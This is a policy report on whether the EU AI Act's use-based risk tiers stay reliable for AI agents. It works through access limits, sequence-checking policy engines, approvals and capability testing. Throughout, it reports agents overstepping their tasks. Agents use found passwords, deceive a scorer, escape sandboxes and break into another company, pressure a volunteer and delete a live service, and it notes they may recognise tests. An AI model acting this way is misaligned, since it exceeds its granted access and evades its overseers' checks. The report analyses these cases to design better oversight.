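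Article 53 does not entitle the customer to any information. The provider of a high-risk system would have to give its customers instructions that cover known risks, but the office agent is not high-risk. Developers publish a good deal anyway. An administrator who read OpenAI's published results could learn that GPT-6 Astra was flagged more times for searching for credentials than its predecessor. But the administrator would have to know which model the agent ran on, and the Act does not require the provider of such a low-tier agent to disclose it.

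The model's provider also needs information from its customers, but the duties covering this are weaker. A customer does not have to tell anyone that it has connected a new tool, or that the agent has logged in to payroll. Signatories of the Code do promise to monitor their models after release, for instance by collecting feedback from users. They must also monitor the model in any agents they sell themselves, so the gap is narrower when one company makes both the model and the agent. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers and a complaint tool, which could help if the people involved recognise that something has gone wrong.

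Better information would still not change the agent's tier. The model provider's tests might show that in one of every hundred tasks, the model uses passwords it finds. The provider could then retrain the model, and a careful company that built agents on it might restrict their access. But the systemic-risk label applies only to the model, not to agents built on it.

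## Can limits on access keep use-based tiers reliable?

A company may not need to know much about the model inside an agent if it tightly restricts what the agent can reach. This is the best defence of use-based tiers. If the office agent can open only meeting recordings and slides, and can email only the people who attended, "summarises meetings" stays an accurate description however capable the model is, so nobody has to assess its capability separately. The defence also works whichever account of overreach is right, because a missing permission stops both an agent that seeks power and one that is only trying to finish a summary.

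### How to hold an agent to its job

Limiting access starts with the inventory of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend. For the office agent, the inventory might list four actions: read the calendar, read the recording, read the slides, and send one email per meeting. If an administrator grants permission for only these actions, the inventory limits what the agent can do as well as describing it.

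Security engineers use the term *least privilege* for giving each account only the access its task requires. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need web search if it already has the current software documentation.

An instruction to the agent, such as "never open personnel files", only makes the action less likely, while a permission check in ordinary software blocks the request whatever the model writes. IMDA therefore prefers fixed limits to instructions, and advises more monitoring or human review wherever a company has to rely on something weaker. The agent should also have its own account, tied to a responsible person or department, and employees should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves.

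Some permitted actions are hard to undo. IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, makes a payment or sends a message, and when it does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work.

Logs of tool use and memory help a company notice when an agent has changed. The company can also convert the agent's instructions and tool list into a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in them changes. Comparing hashes before each task would reveal a new tool or a rewritten instruction, but the company would still need the logs to help it notice when an agent has begun to use the same tools differently.

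### Judging a sequence of actions

Permissions apply to one action at a time, but an agent can overreach using only permitted actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a quarterly report. It reads customer records and financial data, looks up competitors' prices on the web and emails the result to someone outside the company. Each step is allowed, but together they may leak confidential data.

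Their solution is to check each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far. They write a rule as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. *P* is its path, the steps it has completed. *s*\* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which have opened confidential files. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule.

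Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. Instructions to the model do not fit the formula because they change what the agent is likely to propose but do not check any proposal.

Software that Kaptein and colleagues call the policy engine applies the rules. When the agent proposes an action, the engine scores it before it can happen. The engine allows the action, pauses it (to get human approval, for example), or blocks it and ends the task. It records the decision and the information behind it. The rules are deterministic, so the same information always produces the same score, and an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

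One of their rules is meant to prevent data leaks. If the proposed action sends data outside the company, its score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has opened during the task, divided by the scale's maximum. Otherwise the score is 0.

Suppose the company rates its files from 0 to 5. On Monday the office agent opens a sales presentation rated 1 and emails a summary of the meeting to a client who attended. The score is 1/5, or 0.2, and the email goes out. On Tuesday the agent summarises a job interview, opens the applicant's file, rated 4, and prepares an email to an outside recruiter who took part. The score is 0.8, so the engine holds the email for a manager's approval. A permission check would allow both emails, because the agent is permitted to send summaries to people who attended.

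This rule would miss the applicant ranking if the agent sent it only to colleagues. The company could also require approval for any message the agent sends after opening recruitment files. That would catch the ranking but also delay every harmless interview summary.

The engine combines the scores *π*₁, *π*₂ and so on from all the rules into one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…

If the rules are independent, *v* is the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. Scores of 0.2 and 0.5 combine to 0.6. Scores of 0.05 from twenty rules combine to about 0.64, which might block an action that no single rule would block. In practice many rules will depend on the same fact, and the formula will then overstate the risk. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a mode that only logs their decisions before letting them block anything.

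The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its authors belong to Kyvvu, which develops such an engine. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine's scores are still ratings of seriousness rather than tested probabilities. The approach also assumes that every action passes through the engine and that agents do not plan around the rules. They considered the second assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile. That assumption now looks even weaker, because four months later OpenAI's agents broke into another company largely to learn how to fool an automatic scorer.

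The office agent's three kinds of overreach show how differently the measures perform:

| Measure | Ranks job applicants | Logs in to payroll | Issues deadlines unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Make it less likely | Make it less likely | Make it less likely |
| Permissions outside the model | No effect, since mail and files are allowed | Stop it, unless a working password is within reach | No effect, since email is allowed |
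| Rules on sequences | Catch it if someone wrote a suitable rule | Catch it if the login passes through the engine | Hard to write |
| Approval before sending | A careful reader would notice | No effect, since the agent sends nothing | A careful reader would notice |
| Logs | Show it afterwards | Show it afterwards | Show the messages, but not that staff obey them |

No measure handles all three well, and permissions do not restrict the ranking at all, though it does the most to undermine the tier. Defending use-based tiers therefore requires a short list of permissions plus either rules on sequences or attentive reviewers.

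### What official bodies ask for

Singapore has the most complete official guidance. The government launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is not legally binding, and IMDA plans to keep revising it.

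Its most useful company example is Dayos, a business software firm that replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30% it proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. These are risk tiers too, but they apply to actions rather than to the whole product, and the EU AI Act has no equivalent. An agent that drifted from password resets toward security changes would therefore run into a stricter tier.

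However, IMDA measures what an agent *can* do by the tools and permissions it has been given, which is its granted access rather than its reachable scope. The framework's list of factors that raise an agent's risk includes sensitive data and task complexity, but not the capability of the underlying model. IMDA cites summarising internal meetings as an example of an agent use where errors matter less.

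In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out plans for voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A related concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether permissions can change automatically when an agent gets new tools. These are the right questions for use-based tiers, but NIST has not yet published a standard that answers them. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series about the project, appeared on 27 October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against agents and ways to limit them,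 open for comment until 18 December.

American agencies have gone further on testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices for developers that train or evaluate very capable agents. They include least privilege, a strict list of permitted network connections, and instructions that state the limits of the task. The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits an operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in control. This definition, which excludes actions prompted by an attacker, is close to this report's definition of scope expansion. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance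 on securing test sandboxes. The agencies note that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents, though a meeting tool is not the kind of system they have in mind.

The EU's standards could have more influence, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to address where software should enforce an agent's privileges, and the risk management standard to require providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. In early 2026 both were confidential working drafts, planned for completion in the last quarter of the year, and neither had been published by October. The Future Society, a policy organisation that Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

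Even finished standards would leave the defence incomplete, because they support requirements only for high-risk systems. The office agent's low tier is justified only if something restricts the agent to summarising meetings, but the rules for that tier do not require the agent's provider or customer to limit its access.

### Confined for which model?

Let *S* be the agent's assigned scope and let *R*(*m*, *e*) be everything that an agent running on model *m* can reach in environment *e*. The environment includes its permissions, but also every software flaw and forgotten file. The defence requires that

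*R*(*m*, *e*) ⊆ *S*,

which means that everything the agent can reach lies within its assigned scope. A list of permissions describes part of *e* and nothing about *m*. If the provider replaces the model, *R* can grow while *S* and every permission stay the same, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's tests suggests.

Whether an agent is confined therefore depends on both the model and its environment, so a provider that wants to rely on that confinement needs a capability test in a copy of the environment. Watching the agent do ordinary work would not be enough, because an agent that has never tried to get past its access limits provides no evidence that they would hold. The test result would also no longer apply once a stronger model replaced the one tested.

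Defenders can reply that some limits depend much less on the model than others. If the administrator deletes the payroll password, a better model still can't recover it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the first post in the agent identity series, recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for the software that received them, so anyone who finds one gains little. A company that replaced its old passwords with such credentials would make *R* much less sensitive to *m*.

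This is good advice, and it would have prevented some of the break-ins in July. But software has to enforce these limits too, and software has flaws that stronger models are better at finding. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or find abandoned credentials. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They add that AI systems should carry out these attacks only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. That warning is sensible after a year in which several tests leaked onto the internet.

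It is also unclear who would run such a test on the office agent. Its provider cannot see the customer's environment, and few companies that use a meeting tool employ anyone who could test that environment against a persistent agent. The provider could solve part of the problem by running the agent on its own servers, with a narrow connection to each customer's calendar and recordings. It could then test one environment for all its customers.

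### What narrow access and approvals cost

An agent with no access is the safest but does no work, so Kaptein and colleagues model an organisation that maximises the value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations below a fixed budget. An engine that blocked everything would stay within any budget but complete no tasks.

Limiting an agent's access reduces its usefulness less when the work is predictable. Dayos reports that it retired its old helpdesk system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, even though its agent may act alone on only some requests. Helpdesk requests fall into familiar types, so Dayos could decide in advance what each type needed. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, has agents draft reports on the sources of customers' wealth, but they run only when a predefined workflow triggers them and make no decisions. Both accounts come from the companies themselves,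 but they show that narrow agents can be worth having.

Access limits are harder to apply to an agent sold for any task. People buy it because they don't know in advance what it will need to do, and each permission the administrator removes rules out some job a customer might have wanted. The purpose of such agents is also the hardest to describe, so access limits work best at keeping a tier reliable when the description of the agent's purpose was already fairly reliable.

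Approvals are supposed to ease this trade-off by giving an agent broad access but making it stop before dangerous actions. They work only if the approver pays attention. Suppose the office agent covers 200 meetings a day and one assistant approves an email for each. At two minutes per email, this takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, nearly the assistant's whole working day. At 20 seconds, it takes just over an hour, but that is too short to compare a summary with the meeting or to question why three applicants appear in a particular order.

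NIST calls the result "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which criminals send someone so many login requests that the person eventually accepts one. An agent can have the same effect without intending to, because frequent harmless requests teach people to click "allow". Kaptein and colleagues add that an approval covers only the proposed action, while the violation may have happened earlier in the sequence. For example, the agent has already read the applicant's file by the time a manager sees the email to the recruiter.

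IMDA suggests that companies keep approval requests short, state the risk clearly, ask for a written reason before a high-risk approval, and track how often reviewers reject requests and how long they take. A reviewer who approves 500 requests in a row at three seconds each is probably not reading them. Companies could also have people approve a whole plan once rather than each step, though a plan for summarising a meeting would not mention payroll.

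### Do business agents really run on narrow permissions?

Defenders of use-based tiers can argue that most business agents already have narrow permissions, and that most reported cases of overreach involved access that someone had left open by mistake. If so, the remedy is to manage permissions more carefully rather than to create a new kind of regulation.

The available evidence indicates that most companies do not restrict agents to the minimum access. Only about a third of the companies in EMA's survey did so. NIST, drawing on public comments and discussions with industry, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords and that many agents run under an employee's account with all of that employee's permissions. NIST gives no figures, and the survey's sponsor had a commercial interest, but no comparable evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Some large companies are careful.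 The drug maker MSD, for example, confines agents built into outside vendors' software to that software by default, and is adding automatic rule enforcement before it allows higher levels of autonomy.

The second half is partly right, since people had left access open in several of the 2026 cases. O'Flaherty (2026) goes further in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, writing that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. But OpenAI's agents first broke through a working boundary, AISI had opened the internet to its agents on purpose, and OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert in June. Too few of OpenAI's 19 published cases are described in enough detail to show what "most" overreach relied on.

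Even where the reply is correct, it supports the case for assessing capability. Shared files contained old passwords long before there were agents, and for years the main danger was that a person would find them. Whether such a mistake matters now depends on whether the model can recognise the password and work out what it opens. An administrator could have a strong model search the shared files for working credentials before connecting the office agent, and repeat the search whenever a stronger model is released.

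## At which points should capability enter the risk assessment?

An administrator can assess capability when the office agent gets new access and when its model changes, for example by searching the shared files for passwords before connecting the agent and again when a stronger model comes out. Regulators could also require an assessment when the provider first classifies the agent, while a developer tests or uses a model in-house, and after an incident. Assessment at each point has a drawback, and at some points it would have made little difference in the 2026 cases.

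### First classification and new permissions

At first classification, the provider would ask what the agent can do with its tools as well as what it is for. Nannini and colleagues come close to this in their advice to companies that sell general agent platforms. They say such a company can either rule out high-risk uses, by both contract and technical means, or design for the most demanding tier it can foresee. They consider it insufficient to state generally that the system is not for high-risk use if its tools make such uses "technically trivial". A provider could test this by telling the agent to rank a stack of job applications.

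This might have helped with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, whose purpose is not a listed use. Assessing its abilities and tools would have shown that it could delete a live service, as it later did. That ability is a good reason to require approval for deletions. The provider would do the assessment once per product, but it cannot see its customers' systems, so it would still miss the payroll password.

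The customer is better placed to assess a new tool or account. Nannini and colleagues suggest asking whether each tool processes personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The answers help identify which laws apply, but they don't cover what the model might do with the tool.

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority adopted a rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. With wide access, the office agent has all three, because it reads mail from strangers, opens personnel files and sends messages. An administrator can apply the rule in minutes and fix the problem by removing any one of them. But the rule grew out of concern about hijacking, and its result is the same for a weak model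 and a strong one, so the administrator would also have to ask what this particular model could reach from the new account.

If AISI staff had first considered what the strongest models could do with an open internet connection, they might have limited the 122 test runs to the few sites that the agents needed for downloading tools. That would probably have prevented the agent from using fake identities to pressure a volunteer. But it might not have confined every model, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that supplied software packages.

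Companies connect tools often, so a full assessment each time would be expensive, and busy administrators would skip it. A better rule would require one only when the new access lets an agent send data outside the company, change or delete records, or log in to another system. Some agents also find and connect to tools by themselves, a risk that Nannini and colleagues say the draft EU standards do not cover. For those agents, software would have to block any unlisted tool until someone approves it.

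### When a stronger model replaces a weaker one

When a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the change is easy to overlook because the agent's purpose, tools and permissions can all stay the same. One EU test for modified models would not catch it either. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model as the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that switches to a far more capable model without doing any training would stay well below that threshold, which is meant for a different purpose, deciding who is responsible for a modified model.

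The agent's provider usually switches the model, so it should do the testing. It could put the old and new models in the same mock office, plant some credentials, and tell each model to get into payroll. It would then ask both models to write ordinary summaries and check whether either one logged in without being told to.

The provider needs both results because they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the old model can find and use the password in 10% of the tasks where a payroll figure would help, and does so in 10% of those cases, so it logs in during 1% of such tasks. The new model can find and use the password in 80% of these tasks but does so in only 5% of those cases, so it logs in during 4% of the tasks. It overreaches four times as often as the old model, even though it is half as likely to do so when it can.

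These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had fewer serious flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for credential searches.

No published incident clearly resulted from a model upgrade in a customer's product. The best evidence that such an incident could happen is the gap between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network. A company that moved its agent from one model to the other would have good reason to recheck the agent's access limits.

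Capability tests are fairly cheap because one success shows that a model can do something. If the new model can reach payroll in 10% of attempts when told to, 30 attempts have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one success. By contrast, showing that overreach is rare can take about 30,000 clean runs. The fastest run against AISI's hardest network cost about $50, and at that price 30 capability runs would cost about $1,500. Building a realistic mock office would probably cost more than running the tests.

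### Before release and after an incident

Before a dangerous test, a developer would have to assess whether the sandbox can contain the specific model it is about to test. OpenAI could have done this in July, when it rebuilt the package service that agents had taken over. If it had been required to attack the rebuilt service with its own strongest model before resuming its tests, it might have found the flaw that let the agents out again.

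The developer would do most of this work, but the AI Office could check it for the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider must already notify the office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. Legislators would also have to narrow the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing. The main drawback is delay. If delays are long, developers may run fewer dangerous tests and learn less about their models. To limit delays, a rule could cover only tests that remove safeguards or tell the model to carry out attacks. In-house use needs a similar check, because employees may give an unreleased model access to real accounts.

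After an incident, the provider would have to establish which ability the agent used, whether anyone had known about it, and which other products run on the same model. The AI Act already requires investigations after serious incidents with high-risk systems. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the system's provider has no specific duty to report the results, so other companies that use the same model might never learn of them.

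About six weeks before the July escape, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in training had reached the internet. A duty to stop similar runs until the company had reassessed what its models could reach might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The same duty would not have helped with Anthropic's January incident, because no one noticed it for about seven months.

Records of earlier capability tests would also help establish who was at fault. The think tank interface observes that it is hard to show harm was preventable when an agent's decisions are unpredictable. If tests had shown that a model used passwords it came across, its provider could hardly claim that the model's login to a payroll system was unforeseeable. Assessments after incidents are rare, so they require few resources overall, but by then someone may already have been harmed.

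### Six ways to design the tiers

The European Commission's draft guidelines keep use-based tiers and interpret "intended purpose" broadly, so a provider that sets no limits is responsible for the high-risk uses its agent makes feasible. This approach needs no new legislation. But a provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses can upgrade its model without changing its tier, because foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose (WSGR Data Advisor, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026).

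Nannini and colleagues also keep the tiers, but build on an inventory of the agent's actions. They would rate the risk of each action by the type of decision, business process and field of work it is linked to. Software would adjust the rating as the agent worked, using signs such as the model's confidence, so the same kind of email might need approval on one occasion but not another. Capability could enter through those adjustments, but a confident model may still exceed its scope.

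Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt propose that regulators look at the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, and at the contract, tort and financial law that already governs them. They observe that an agent can gain new access and become riskier without its provider's duties increasing. Their proposal sets a direction but leaves the details to future work.

Hacker and Holweg call for more oversight of the "orchestration layer", which divides a job among several agents and collects their results. An error there can spread through the whole network. They consider a new category of "GPAI agents", whose providers would have duties like those of model providers, but conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. For now they would keep risk tiers based on the deployment setting and require regular human reviews of agents in high-risk uses. In April they thought the case for a separate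 category was more theoretical than empirical. Three months later one of OpenAI's agents was directing many others, so coordination now looks like a more practical concern. But nobody had built that agent as a coordinator, so a rule for designated coordinators would not have covered it.

Other researchers grade agents by autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these levels and asks for stricter controls at the higher ones:

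| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks |
| 4 | Approver | Approves actions in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | Can only monitor |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and environment. This separation is useful because a company can run a strong model under close supervision. But it also means the autonomy level does not show what the agent can reach, and an agent may exceed the level its designers chose. For example, an office agent set to level 4 that logs in to payroll without asking has acted at level 5.

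Legislators would also have to choose a scale of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out several, including one that starts with a system that performs a single automated task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels, from observing to delegating authority to other agents, and separates autonomy from permission to act. In the EU, grading by autonomy would also conflict with the Commission's draft guidelines. Human involvement does not change a system's tier under the draft, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. Autonomy levels could still help decide how much oversight a system needs within its tier.

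Legislators could instead require approval for the most capable models before release. The AI Act does not generally require regulators to approve AI systems before sale. The closest example is a US Senate bill that would make developers of advanced models join a government testing programme. Approval would depend directly on capability, but it would come before anyone knows which accounts the model will have.

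### The office agent on two models

The following table illustrates the six designs by applying them to the office agent, and adds a seventh that considers access and capability together. With narrow access, the agent can open only recordings and slides and can email only the people who attended. With wide access, it can read all staff mail and shared files, including job applications and the note with the payroll password, and can email anyone. The weaker model overlooks the password, while the stronger one recognises it and can use it. In all four combinations of access and model, the provider sells the agent for meeting summaries and consistently excludes high-risk uses, and the agent sends its summaries without asking.

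A "low" grade carries the agent's present duties, "medium" adds logs and monitoring, and "high" also requires an assessment before use. The first row follows an official text. The other rows are interpretations, because the designs' advocates have not graded this agent.

| Design | Narrow access, weaker model | Narrow access, stronger model | Wide access, weaker model | Wide access, stronger model |
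|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading of purpose | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Inventory of actions | Low | Low | High, unless software blocks recruitment files | High, unless software blocks recruitment files |
| Environment and permissions | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Coordinating layer | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Autonomy levels | High | High | High | High |
| Approval for the most capable models | Low | Low, but the model needs approval | Low | Low, but the model needs approval |
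| Access and capability together | Low | Low, if a test confirms the limits | Medium | High |

Most of the designs would leave the agent with narrow access and a weak model alone. Autonomy grading is the exception, because nobody approves the agent's summaries. The company could lower the grade by adding an approver, but that would be a lot of work for a tool that can email only people who were in the room.

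The six designs differ most in how they tier agents with wide access. The inventory and permissions designs raise the tier based on what the agent is allowed to open, regardless of its model, while the approval design considers the model but not the access. None of the six singles out the agent with both wide access and a strong model, the only one of the four that can log in to payroll.

A model upgrade alone should raise the tier when the new model can reach something outside the assigned scope that the old one could not, and only the model's own restraint stops it from doing so. In the table, this happens when the agent with wide access moves to the stronger model. With narrow access, an upgrade should prompt a test, and the tier should rise only if the model gets past the access limits. A low rate of overreach in tests would be a reason for lighter safeguards, but not for ignoring the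 upgrade, because the model may have recognised the tests.

The customer could reverse the increase by deleting the password and narrowing the agent's access, so the same product might be in different tiers at two companies. This departs from EU law, where a provider can classify a product once for every member state. Colorado's law is closer, because a deployer's duties there depend on how the tool actually affects decisions.

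A higher tier would also change what the company would have to be able to prove. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that for high-risk agents, reconstructing who authorised each action is a legal obligation. The law does not prescribe particular software for this. For the payroll login, the company would need records showing which account the agent had used and whether anyone had approved it.

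### Would the extra assessments be worth the cost?

Adding capability to the assessment could impose heavy duties on harmless tools. In *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte thinks the Commission's draft already significantly broadens the practical scope of the high-risk rules. Classification is also difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. Legislators had not finished the Act at the time of the study, but some cases remain unclear, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as part of a "vocational training institution".

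If capability alone raised the tier, nearly every office tool would move up as models improved. Combining capability with access avoids this, because the provider of a harmless tool can keep it in its tier by limiting its access. It is also much easier to tell whether a model used a planted password than whether an employer is a training institution. Agents sold for any task would carry more duties, since customers buy them for their wide access. That seems reasonable, because those agents can also do the most damage.

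Hacker and Holweg worry about the burden on the many small companies that build agents on other companies' models, though they give no figures. Their discussion suggests reducing it by addressing shared risks once, at the source. A model's provider could publish the results of a standard mock-office test with each release, so that a small company would need to test only its own tools and permissions. The AI Office could help by specifying which uses the test must cover. Gardhouse and Oueslati have already asked it to clarify which agent integrations a model's provider must foresee.

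Hacker and Holweg would also require model providers to cooperate with a customer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Negotiators removed model providers from that duty while drafting the Act, so the customer may have no right to information from the company that knows most about the model.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Sol took part in the July attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a summer test of an agent could be obsolete by autumn. Testers could limit each result to a particular model version, set of tools and set of permissions, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Results should also expire, because AISI found that the same model can do more when given more computing power.

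Frequent testing could discourage useful upgrades. GPT-6 Astra overreached less than Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that made upgrading harder could keep Sol in use. This is a good reason to start with 30 capability runs and require longer tests only if the model reaches something it shouldn't.

The shortage of regulators is the hardest problem to reduce. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025. METR alone employs 30 people, mostly to evaluate the risks of agents built on the most capable models. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and up to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. Meanwhile, Hacker and Holweg cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from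 less than 5% in early 2025.

An authority with those resources could not approve every agent, but it could perhaps examine the few most capable models before release and leave providers to test the agents built on them. Providers would have an incentive to test less thoroughly, so they should have to keep their mock environments and logs for inspectors. An inspector who doubted a result could then repeat the 30 runs without building a new test.
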